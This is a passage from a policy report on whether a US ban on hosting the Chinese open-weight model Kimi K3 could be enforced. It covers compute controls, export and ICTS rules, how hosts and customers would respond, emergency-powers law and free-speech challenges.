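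| Reporting the results of capability tests | Deployable | No |
| Logging the sources behind an answer | Deployable | No |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Deployable | No |
| Licensing and access control | Deployable | For the machine, not the model |
| Filtering answers | Deployable | No |
| Restricting where inference runs | Deployable | Yes |
| Rate limits | Deployable | On chips and hours, not tokens |
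| Rules on what agents may do | Deployable | No |
| Isolating the tools that agents use | Deployable | Only by restricting the network |
| An off-switch | Deployable | Yes, it can shut the machine down |

Most of the mechanisms work inside the software that runs the model. A customer who rents a machine controls that software and can turn the mechanisms off. The rental company can still identify the customer, limit how many chips the customer gets and shut the machine down, but it needs some other reason to suspect that the customer is running K3.

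Ansari uses "deployable" to mean that the technology exists, and analyses separately who could defeat it. The deployable mechanisms are adequate when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or moderate skill, but none is adequate against a company backed by a state. Someone who rents a machine to get round a ban is both the operator and the user, so the assumption that the operator cooperates fails. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five.

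Identity checks would let police trace a customer after an attack, and might deter people who don't want to rent a large machine under their own name. They would do much less to stop a careful person with a plausible company and a working credit card.

### What American law requires

The United States has begun to regulate remote access to accelerators, but its rules concern who uses the chips. The most important is the Commerce Department's export rule on chips for foreign data centres, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran.

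A foreign data centre that starts providing that much computing power to such companies needs a licence even for chips installed earlier, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Access through an intermediary also counts. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, and Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that the department will decide applications case by case.

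In practice, the rule means chip suppliers have to ask foreign data centres whether their customers belong to the restricted group. If a data centre can't or won't give enough information, the department may presume that the supplier knew of a violation, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also requires some chip exporters to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places, and to show that the recipient will screen its customers.

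The November rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's computing power. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low, because an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The limit is still about 23 times the computing power Hyperstack used to run K3.

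According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for the restricted companies. This is the closest the rule comes to regulating models, and it still depends on who receives the model. The rule does not apply to an American who rents eight B300s in Texas to run K3.

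The rule may also face a legal challenge. The department used to say that selling computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would do this by adding remote access to the activities that the department can control under export law. It would apply to foreign persons who use American-controlled technology over a network, if the department finds that this use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The bill does not name any AI model. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not become law when the November rule came out.

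Congress may also restrict remote use of advanced chips by Chinese AI companies, through the AI Overwatch Act. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an updated version that would permanently ban such access to the most advanced chips. A companion measure would require a way to track chips sent abroad. Nvidia has said that it will require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report where its processors are. This helps to find smuggled chips, but it doesn't show which model a chip is running.

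In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have come closer to general customer checks. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. No final version seems to have appeared. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on returning to office in January 2025. Even if the rule had taken full effect, it would not have applied to American customers, and the reports would have covered training rather than the use of a finished model.

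None of these measures bans anyone from running a particular model. They could still make a later ban easier to enforce, because data centres that already check who owns their customers would have records that investigators could search. To cover K3, however, a government would have to extend the checks to domestic customers and to machines with only eight chips.

### Small rental markets and pooled hardware

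A law that covered the large rental companies would still leave smaller ones uncovered. Some online marketplaces let owners rent out their machines to strangers. The marketplace handles the payments, so a government could make it check both owners and renters. The government has less influence over an owner who rents directly to acquaintances.

Regulators can find the owners of these machines more easily because the machines are so large. Few hobbyists own eight linked B300s, and a business that does can be traced through its address and heavy electricity use. Finding owners gets harder as older machines become cheaper second-hand, particularly if customers will accept a compressed, less accurate copy of the model.

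People can also pool ordinary computers over the internet. Seven PCs with 256 GB of memory each could hold K3, with each PC storing about a seventh of the layers and passing its results to the next. An ordinary PC reads its memory at about 90 GB per second, so reading the 137 GB that K3 uses for each token would take about 1.5 seconds. If each step between homes added 0.05 seconds, the group would produce roughly one token every two seconds, and a 2,000-token answer would take about an hour.

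Few people would put up with that for everyday work, although someone with a handful of important questions might. The arrangement would also complicate a ban, because each owner would have only part of the model and could not produce an answer alone. The law would have to treat the group as one operator, and a regulator would have to find seven households that look from outside as if they are playing an online game.

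## Whether hosting companies would obey, and where their customers would go

A hosting ban on Kimi K3 fails if companies keep selling access illegally, or if their customers find another seller. The fourth premise of the case for a ban is that neither will happen. Large American hosts would almost certainly obey, but their customers might switch to a company abroad, which can sell the same model over the internet.

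### Who serves the largest open models

Seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights. By 25 November 2026 there were 19, according to OpenRouter's page *Kimi K3*, including Wafer, Relace, inference.net, Chutes and DigitalOcean. Most are specialists little known outside the industry. The 19 providers run 28 endpoints, or separate connections to the model, because some sell it at more than one speed or price.

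The busiest endpoint handled 14.4 per cent of K3's tokens on OpenRouter, and the top five handled half. One company can own several endpoints, so hosting may be more concentrated than this. A regulator would have to deal with only about 20 companies on OpenRouter.

K3's size doesn't seem to have deterred many hosts. Token Monopoly, an anonymous price tracker, lists 22 hosts for Kimi K2.6, which has about a third as many parameters as K3 (*Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*).

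The market for hosting AI models in general is larger and growing. OpenRouter's *Providers* page listed 67 companies in the spring of 2026, including closed-model developers such as OpenAI. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) counted 103 by late August, 82 of them with measurable traffic. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the growth in providers to open models, which let a company enter the business without training its own.

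Some of the biggest hosts are Chinese. Vantage reports that on 27 November DeepSeek processed 16.7 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and Tencent 12.5 per cent. The largest specialist hosts, DeepInfra and Wafer, processed 7.8 and 5.3 per cent. OpenRouter has customers worldwide, so these are not shares of the American market, but they show that many customers already use hosts that an American ban might not reach.

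Most inference providers get their computing power from the big clouds and from firms that specialise in renting out accelerators, according to ABI Research. A government that couldn't reach a provider directly might therefore be able to reach the company that supplies its computing power.

### What the routing figures leave out

OpenRouter publishes unusually detailed figures on AI use, but the investment firm Activant Capital estimates that it carries only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's tokens. OpenRouter's customers tend to be startups and people trying things out, while large companies mostly buy access from the big clouds.

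Fireworks, an American inference provider, says it processes 25 trillion tokens a day, which Activant puts at about nine times OpenRouter's volume. That ratio is either out of date or based on a different way of counting, because Vantage's figures imply that OpenRouter handled around 35 trillion tokens on 27 November. Fine-tuned models account for 95 per cent of Fireworks' traffic, and OpenRouter doesn't host such models. A ban that covered only a model's original weights would miss almost all business of this kind.

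*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of American token requests on the routing service OpenRouter in August. The House committees that investigated Chinese models warned that such figures could "drastically understate" use of those models, because they leave out private deployments, where people run the models themselves.

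A hosting ban would stop the traffic missing from these figures that goes directly to Fireworks or a big cloud, but not the traffic that runs on companies' own or rented machines. No one seems to have measured how large each part is, which makes the figures hard to use for judging a ban.

Most K3 customers probably use a hosting company. Analysts expect few to run a model of its size themselves because of the cost, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. But those few could use a lot of the tokens. Self-hosting makes financial sense mainly for heavy users, such as a company with several hundred programmers, and one such company can use more tokens than thousands of casual customers.

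### How hosts responded to K3's licence

Moonshot's licence for K3 offers a small test of whether hosts follow rules about a file anyone can download. It requires any business that sells "Model as a Service" to have a separate agreement with Moonshot once its yearly revenue passes $20 million. Moonshot defines the term as giving third parties access to a model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data.

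Legislators drafting a hosting ban could borrow the licence's definition of Model as a Service, which settles several hard cases. The licence exempts companies that use K3 only internally, services that only relay requests to another host, and products that limit the model to particular features. An Airbnb refund assistant would probably not count as Model as a Service, but a general chat service that took any prompt might. If the ban also exempted relays, OpenRouter could still send Americans' requests to hosts abroad.

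Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because it covers almost every cloud platform that resells models. The threshold is based on all of a company's revenue, including revenue that didn't come from K3.

The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from seven to 19 in four months despite the requirement. Reuters' sources said in August that Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller cloud platforms. It was then asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of what they would earn from K3. Those talks were at an early stage, and the companies had not yet agreed how to split the revenue, who could see which data, or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold.

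The three big clouds could have downloaded the weights in July like everyone else. They negotiated instead, which suggests that they take even a private company's licence seriously. Microsoft's catalogue does offer K3, but through Fireworks. The catalogue page, *FW-Kimi-K3*, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems.

Hosts also pass rules on to their customers. The software company Databricks, which hosts Kimi models itself, forbids customers from removing Moonshot's notices or using the models to build competing AI systems. A government could require hosts to pass on its own conditions too.

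The prices are weaker evidence. On the day of the release, most of the seven hosts charged exactly what Moonshot did, but hosts often copy the developer's price anyway, so the match doesn't show that Moonshot's contracts fixed the price. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 providers in late 2025 and found that, for many models, listed prices clustered around the developer's own. Seven of the hosts on Token Monopoly's list also match Moonshot's price for K2.6, although Moonshot didn't require a separate agreement until K3.

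K3's prices have since spread out. In late November, ten of the 28 endpoints still charged Moonshot's launch prices of $3 for input and $15 for output, but output prices on the others ranged from $9.50 to $22.50. The busiest endpoint was one of the cheapest.

Obeying the licence also costs a host much less than obeying a ban would. At Moonshot's prices, typical coding work brings in about 61 cents per million tokens, as estimated earlier, and the chips cost 10 to 14 cents. If Moonshot took 30 per cent, or 18 cents, the host would still have about 30 cents for its other costs and profit. A ban would take away all the host's revenue from K3. Hosts' willingness to pay for permission therefore doesn't show that they would give up the model under a ban.

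### How AI companies responded to Washington

The June 2026 export-control letter is a better test of what companies will give up. Anthropic complied by withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone, so it lost sales to Americans even though the letter allowed those sales.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners," National Law Review reports. OpenAI meanwhile agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to Dawn. Both companies acted without waiting for a published rule.

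Nvidia had similarly complied in April 2025, when the department sent it a private letter requiring a licence to export its H20 chips to China. It took a $5.5 billion charge as a result. Since Nvidia accepted a loss of that size because of a letter, an American cloud provider is unlikely to defy a published law to keep selling one Chinese model.

Large American hosts would have a lot to lose by defying a ban. They have offices, staff, bank accounts and data centres within reach of American courts. Their lenders and insurers don't want to finance a crime, and many of their corporate customers have lawyers who would tell them to leave. Together AI and Fireworks each have annualised revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), and neither would sensibly risk that to host K3.

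A ban on K3 alone would also cost hosts fairly little, because accelerators can run other models. A host could delete K3 and rent the same machine to users of Meta's Muse Spark Open the same day. A ban on all Chinese models would cost them much more. Vantage reports that a single DeepSeek model accounts for 84 per cent of DeepInfra's tokens on OpenRouter and 48 per cent of its estimated billings there. A company in that position would probably still obey, but it would have a strong reason to lobby against the ban or challenge it in court.

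### Hosts that might not obey

One letter was enough to stop access to Anthropic's closed models, but dozens of companies can serve K3, and any that stopped could download it again and resume. Some are small enough to close and reopen under another name.

Small companies have been slow to give up cheap Chinese technology before. In a November report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on China (2026) describe how Congress warned about Huawei's network equipment in 2012. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The carriers were ignoring a warning rather than breaking a law, so the comparison is more relevant to Dean Ball's proposal for official warnings than to a ban. Still, it shows that small firms may need money as well as instructions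 to switch.

A host that breaks the law has to advertise, so an inspector can find it the way a customer does, open an account and buy a few cents' worth of tokens. The host could rename the model and sell it only to people it trusts, but it would lose most of the market and could no longer keep prices low by sharing a machine among many customers.

An American ban would be harder to enforce against foreign hosts because they may not be breaking any law that applies to them. The table gives a rough guess at how each kind of host would respond.

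| Host | What the US government could threaten | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Big American cloud | A business worth vastly more than its sales of K3 | Stops at once |
| American inference specialist | The whole company, its investors and its rented chips | Stops, and serves other models on the same machines |
| Very small American host | The company, if anyone notices it | Usually stops; a few might rename the model |
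| Foreign host with American customers or suppliers | Its sales in the United States and its supply of chips | May block Americans if Washington presses it |
| Foreign host without them | Very little | Carries on |
| Moonshot itself | Its American revenue and access to overseas data centres | Carries on serving whoever can reach it |

A new US rule has partly tested the threat to cut off a foreign company's supply of chips. In November the Commerce Department announced the rule, which covers overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. That same week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data-centre operators have until 17 February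 2027 to get permission to continue such services.

So American rules can change what happens in an Indonesian data centre, at least while its operator wants American chips. But Moonshot has stepped up its efforts to find computing power in Europe, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The rule also concerns computing supplied to Chinese companies, so it wouldn't cover a Brazilian company that serves K3 to Americans. Washington would need a new rule, or an agreement with Brazil, to stop that.

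### Where American customers could go

Liao, in *China AI System #4*, lists five common ways for developers outside China to use a Chinese open model:

- a router such as OpenRouter
- an inference provider
- a big cloud's catalogue
- their own or rented machines
- the Chinese developer's own API

An American hosting ban would cut off access to the models through inference providers and cloud catalogues under American jurisdiction. The Chicago programmer could still buy access directly from Moonshot, at the same list price that most American hosts charged at first.

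Somebody who already uses a router can change hosts with almost no effort. OpenRouter automatically sends a request to another provider if the first one fails. If American hosts dropped K3 and foreign ones stayed on the list, the programmer's coding assistant might keep working without anyone changing a setting. But OpenRouter is an American company, so a law that also covered routing could stop this.

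Many of Moonshot's customers evidently moved to other hosts within weeks of the release of K3's weights. Before the release, nobody else could host K3, and Moonshot handled a little over 2 per cent of all tokens on OpenRouter. Its share fell to 1 per cent by mid-August and 0.2 per cent by 11 October, Vantage reports. Some customers must have lost interest in K3 instead, and growth in OpenRouter's total traffic would also have lowered Moonshot's share.

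Those customers had plenty of hosts to choose from. After a ban, the remaining hosts would need enough machines to serve the American hosts' customers too. Moonshot's traffic can be used to estimate roughly how many. On its busiest days in July, it processed about 200 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. An eight-chip B300 machine can handle around 4.2 billion tokens a day of coding-agent work, so 48 machines could have handled that traffic if the load were steady. Allowing for busy hours, perhaps 100 machines would be needed, at a cost of about $50 million.

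If OpenRouter carried 5 to 10 per cent of K3's total use, replacing the capacity for all K3 use would take 1,000 to 2,000 machines and cost $500 million to $1 billion. K3's traffic has changed since July, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. A foreign start-up could serve the keenest users with a few machines, but serving all of them would require one or more large companies.

Spare capacity outside the two leading countries is also limited. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China about 15 per cent, which leaves roughly a tenth for everyone else. OpenRouter doesn't currently offer K3 to customers who want their requests to stay in the European Union, which suggests that there is still little European hosting of the model. Moonshot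 had to turn away new subscribers in July because it had too few machines.

Most American businesses probably wouldn't move to a foreign host to keep using K3. Interconnected notes that some customers don't want to send sensitive data to systems that a Chinese company controls, and Airbnb uses only approved American providers. Businesses like these would sooner change models than hosts. Demirer and colleagues found frequent turnover among the leading models, so customers change models fairly often.

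Changing models still takes work. Li and colleagues found that older models kept much of their traffic after better ones came out. They suggest that a company that has tested a model and adjusted its prompts to suit it may prefer to keep using it. American models can also cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren's summary of the House report. If a ban covered every Chinese model, some companies would find foreign hosting worth the trouble.

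Customers who did move might get worse service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on competing hosts and found that quality, speed and reliability varied sharply between hosts. One host's version of a model was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning. A higher price usually bought more speed but didn't reliably predict quality. This gives some support to Ball's warning that a ban would drive startups to worse providers, although the study compared hosts in an open market, not under a ban.

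### Claude's resellers in China

China already has a market in AI models that people can't buy directly. Anthropic does not sell Claude there, but in May 2026 Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab documented a thriving trade in resold access. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that the resellers operated openly on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Telegram. Some charged as little as a tenth of Anthropic's official price.

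At that price, customers may not get what they paid for. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that such services may swap in a different model, keep users' data or encrypt it poorly. The ministry has its own reasons to discourage people from using American models, but nothing stops an anonymous reseller from doing all three.

In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, whether or not they went through these resellers. It attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Moonshot denies that K3 owes its performance to distillation. Even so, nearly 200 million exchanges is a lot of access to a model that only Anthropic and its partners can run, and whose users Anthropic can monitor and cut off.

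After a ban, an American who wanted K3 would have an easier time getting it than a Chinese customer has getting Claude, because nobody controls all the copies and a foreign host could sell access openly under its own name. But Chinese customers put up with resellers because they think Claude is better than what they can get at home. Americans can legally buy models that are better than K3, so most of them would have less reason to seek it out.

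Anthropic's and OpenAI's countermeasures also seem to have delayed Z.ai, a determined and well-funded company, although millions of exchanges got through. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model in November and missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a story carried by The Business Times, that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason.

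### What happened when Britain blocked pirate sites

File sharing offers a precedent, because researchers measured where people went after the sites they used were blocked. British courts ordered internet providers to block websites that offered pirated films and music, at first a few at a time and later dozens. In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020), Danaher, Hersh and colleagues compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users and non-users, before and after each round of blocking.

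In 2012 the providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most famous of these sites. Its users visited other pirate sites more often, and also sites offering VPNs, which can get round a block by sending traffic through another country. They did not turn to legal services. When the providers blocked 53 sites at about the same time in 2014, piracy fell, and the affected users increased their use of paid legal services by 7 to 12 per cent. Blocking 19 sites in 2013 had similar results.

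The people who gave up in 2014 could presumably have found another site or paid for a VPN, but finding a replacement had apparently become enough of a nuisance that they preferred a legal subscription. If hosting works the same way, a ban that removes one provider, or covers one country when nearby countries have many hosts, will mostly move customers to other hosts. A ban that removes nearly all the convenient hosts at once could reduce total use even though some remain.

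Unlike Britain's blocks, a hosting ban wouldn't stop residents from reaching foreign sites. Unless Washington also blocked foreign hosts or persuaded other governments to join the ban, Americans could use those hosts as easily as before. But replacement hosts would be fewer and appear more slowly than new pirate sites, because a pirate site needs little more than a cheap server and a list of links, while a new host for K3 needs about half a million dollars' worth of accelerators or several hundred dollars a day to rent them.

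### Whether use would move out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting open models makes AI use harder to supervise, because people who lose their legal supplier and have no supervised alternative turn to foreign providers, private machines and informal channels. Authorities then know less about how people use the models, and the risk may not have fallen much.

As evidence of the habit, Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. In 69 per cent of their organisations, the leaders suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools the employer had prohibited. The survey shows that some employees break workplace bans, but not how many, because an organisation with one disobedient employee counts the same as one where everybody ignores the rule. It also didn't measure how many people would have used the tools if their employer had allowed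 it.

The usual reply is that even a small obstacle deters people who don't care much which model they use. Somebody who picked K3 from a menu because it was cheap will pick another model from the menu when K3 is removed. To keep using K3, they would have to find a foreign host, decide whether to trust it, work out how to pay it and perhaps explain the choice to an employer.

Both sides can be right, because a ban can greatly reduce use of a model and also make the remaining users harder to investigate. If 1,000 Americans use K3 through American hosts, and after a ban 900 switch to other models while 100 switch to foreign hosts, American use of K3 falls by 90 per cent. But before the ban, investigators with a court order could have asked an American host for the records of any of the 1,000, and they can no longer do that for the 100 who still use K3. Those 100 are also the people who wanted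 K3 the most, and anyone who chose it for a criminal purpose is more likely to be among them than among the 900.

How much investigators would lose depends on what hosts record. Many hosts promise business customers that they keep no copies of prompts, and in those cases an American host might have little to hand over beyond a name and a payment record. A host in a friendly country could provide the same information, though more slowly.

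Gomes thinks regulators would lose track of fewer users if a restriction came with a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud. For K3, this could mean letting a few hosts keep serving the model if they check who their customers are and watch for misuse. Ordinary customers would then have little reason to go abroad, so foreign hosts would have a smaller market. Those who left anyway would mostly be people who objected to the monitoring or couldn't pass the checks.

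## The legal power to forbid hosting

Large American hosts would almost certainly stop serving Kimi K3 if a valid law required it. No existing federal power was written to forbid hosting a model, so the government would have to interpret one broadly or ask Congress for a new one. The existing powers deal with exports and with transactions that involve foreigners, and a copy of K3 on a server in Texas may involve neither. Congress has much more freedom, limited mainly by the First Amendment.

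### The Entity List points the wrong way

Adding Moonshot to the Commerce Department's Entity List would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but downloading K3 only involves receiving a file. Paying Moonshot isn't an export of technology either, so a host could in principle keep a contract with the company if it sent only money.

A listing would still make hosts nervous. A host's engineers often exchange code with a model's developer to make the model run faster, and an engineer who sent Moonshot an unpublished improvement might be exporting technology without a licence. A host could avoid this risk by publishing its improvements, but some lawyers would advise dropping the model.

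The department could instead try to control the weights themselves. But the export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this exception as a way of protecting free access to information. The department left open-weight models out of its first controls on model weights in January 2025, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. That May, it announced it was rescinding the rule. According to National Law Review, the department only stopped enforcing the rule, and the text is still in the federal regulations. The rule also covers models trained abroad in data centres built around American chips, but the department would have to remove the exemption for published weights before it could use the rule against K3.

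That would control only exports, and most of what an American host does is not exporting. Cloud computing had traditionally fallen outside the export rules because the customer never receives the underlying technology, though the June 2026 letter to Anthropic treated a foreigner's access to a model as an export. Even under that interpretation, a host could still serve K3 to an American citizen in Chicago. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights if the government applies them at the right choke points, but they are poorly suited to restricting a host's domestic sales.

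### The ICTS rules

The ICTS rules are a closer match because they concern foreign technology coming into the United States. They rest on a 2019 executive order that lets the Commerce Department prohibit the "acquisition, importation, transfer, installation, dealing in, or use" of information technology from a foreign adversary if the risk is unacceptable. China is a listed adversary, and the rules mention AI. A company that loads K3 onto its accelerators and sells the answers is using and dealing in software that a Chinese company developed.

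The Kaspersky prohibition of 2024 shows what an order might look like. It stopped Kaspersky from selling its antivirus program in the United States or updating copies already there, and stopped other companies from reselling it. It did not penalise people who kept using the program. A hosting ban similarly distinguishes supplying a product from using it.

But Kaspersky's program needed constant updates from Moscow, and each update was a new dealing with a Russian company. The department's other precedent, on connected cars, also involved products that communicate with the outside world. Once a host has downloaded K3, it needs nothing more from Moonshot. The executive order also applies only to transactions involving property in which a foreigner has some interest. If a small American host downloads K3 from Hugging Face, an American company, and sells the model's answers to an American programmer,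 it's not obvious what the foreign interest is.

The government's best reply is probably that copyright gives Moonshot an interest in every copy of K3. Moonshot published K3 under a licence, and a licensor normally keeps some rights in what it licenses. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all, because an algorithm, not a human author, set the numbers.

### Emergency powers and the Berman Amendment

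The 2019 order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets a president block foreign property and prohibit transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury's sanctions lists are based on the same law. They are far stricter than the Entity List, because Americans generally may not do any business with a company whose property the Treasury has blocked.

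Congress limited this power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which it widened in 1994. The amendment bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", "directly or indirectly". Its open-ended list of examples includes films, artworks and CD-ROMs, and the protection applies whatever the format and whether or not anyone pays.

Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official and an expert on export and transaction controls, thinks this could protect open weights. According to Interconnected, he has argued that courts might not let the government prohibit the use of a model that an American downloads, because the download could count as an exempt transfer of information instead of a controlled service or other transaction. He presents this as an uncertainty and does not predict that the government would lose. Harrell does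 not oppose controls in general, and in *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (2025) he called for a more systematic framework for dealing with Chinese software and connected devices.

The closest precedent supports Harrell's caution. In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, and the Commerce Department then prohibited a list of transactions, including providing internet hosting to the app. The government said that it was regulating dealings between companies and leaving users' videos alone. Two federal trial judges, in Washington and Pennsylvania, blocked the prohibitions before they could take full effect. Both found that the plaintiffs were likely to win, partly because cutting off the businesses behind the app would indirectly regulate the informational materials that its users exchanged. President Biden withdrew the order in 2021, so no appeals court ruled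 on the question.

A lawyer defending a ban on hosting K3 could distinguish those cases in two ways. First, people watch videos to learn or be entertained, while nobody reads a file of 2.8 trillion numbers. Second, the Treasury interprets the amendment as protecting only material that already exists. K3's weights existed before the host downloaded them, but the answer to the Chicago programmer's question didn't exist until the host's machine generated it. The government could therefore concede that the file is exempt and still claim power over the service.

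Under that argument, however, the more firmly the government separates the service from the Chinese file, the less foreign the service looks. If the answer is generated in Texas and sent to Chicago, nobody has imported it, and the government still has to explain what foreign transaction it wants to prohibit.

A court may soon have to interpret the Berman Amendment further. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington on 23 June 2026 over the letter to Anthropic, and one of its arguments, according to Harvard Law Review, is that Fable and its outputs are informational materials. But the case concerns a closed American model and the export rules, which come from a statute with no such amendment. The judge could decide the case without ruling on that argument.

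The Supreme Court has also become stricter about IEEPA. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, it held that the act does not authorise tariffs. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Court contrasted IEEPA with a trade law that does mention duties. The ruling suggests that the justices will want to find a power in the text before they let a president use it. This doesn't directly protect hosts, because IEEPA explicitly mentions prohibiting transactions.

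### What a signed contract changes

K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, and Interconnected argues that this makes them much easier to regulate. Before K3, an American provider could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. A host that signs a contract and shares revenue is clearly doing business with a Chinese firm. The ICTS order lists an interest in a contract to provide technology as one kind of foreign interest. If the Treasury put Moonshot on its sanctions list, a host carrying out its contract would be doing business with a sanctioned company.

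This argument looks right, though limited. A contract gives the government the foreign transaction it needs, and a payment to Moonshot in Beijing is hard to describe as informational material. If Moonshot were sanctioned, a large host couldn't lawfully keep its agreement with the company, and hosting K3 without one would breach the licence. Together, the sanctions and the licence would work much like a hosting ban on K3 for every company above the revenue threshold, even without a government rule about hosting.

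Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that improperly copy American models by querying them. According to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms*, the draft would prompt officials to consider adding offenders to the Entity List and sanctioning them under IEEPA.

If it faced sanctions, Moonshot could undo much of this effect by republishing K3 under a licence that let anyone host it for free. Hosts would then need no contract, and the government would have to win the argument about downloads made without one. Some Chinese developers already use such licences. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, so the contract argument never applied to that model. The argument also doesn't cover hosts below K3's revenue threshold.

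As a fallback, the host could cite the word "indirectly" in the Berman Amendment and argue that an order against its agreement with Moonshot is really an attempt to keep K3 from Americans. The judges in the TikTok cases looked past the business contracts to what the government was trying to stop. But courts have long accepted ordinary sanctions on foreign companies, so this argument would probably be harder to win than a case about a free download.

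### A new statute

The Berman Amendment limits only what presidents may do under IEEPA. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a separate law, as Congress did with TikTok. After the 2020 orders failed in court, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in April 2024. The act made it illegal to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States through an app store or an internet hosting service unless its Chinese owner sold it. A company that broke the rule could owe up to $5,000 for each user it helped to reach the app, so a host with 100,000 users would risk a penalty of $500 million.

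The existing act would not stop an American company from hosting K3, because it covers only apps operated by companies under a foreign adversary's control. Congress could write a law that did by keeping the act's hosting provision and fines but applying them to a list of models instead of apps. Selling access to an AI model is interstate commerce, so Congress's basic power to regulate it is not in serious doubt. A law that named Moonshot might be challenged on the grounds that legislatures may not punish a particular company without trial. Kaspersky made this argument against a ban on its software in federal agencies, and the appeals court in Washington rejected it in 2018.

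An import ban would be a worse template than a statute about serving. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed prohibiting the import of AI technology and intellectual property developed in China, starting 180 days after the law passed. That delay would give everyone who wanted a copy of an open-weight model time to get one. The bill's wording also leaves open the questions raised in the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, such as what happens to an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, or to a Chinese model that an American startup has improved. A statute about serving would have to answer these questions too, but it could at least state that private use stays legal.

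Passing a law doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce it. The TikTok ban took effect on 19 January 2025, and President Trump suspended enforcement for about a year while arranging a sale.

### Whether the First Amendment protects hosting

Any of these measures could face a free-speech challenge, which is almost the only kind of challenge a statute could face. Moonshot, as a foreign company located abroad, would have weak constitutional rights of its own, so the plaintiffs would more likely be American hosts and American customers who want the model's answers.

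The argument that open weights are speech goes back to fights over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and needed permission to publish it from the State Department, which refused. Bernstein sued and won, first before a trial judge and then before a Ninth Circuit appeals panel, which reasoned that cryptographers express scientific ideas in source code as mathematicians do in equations. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the panel's opinion has no legal force. Other courts followed its reasoning anyway. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

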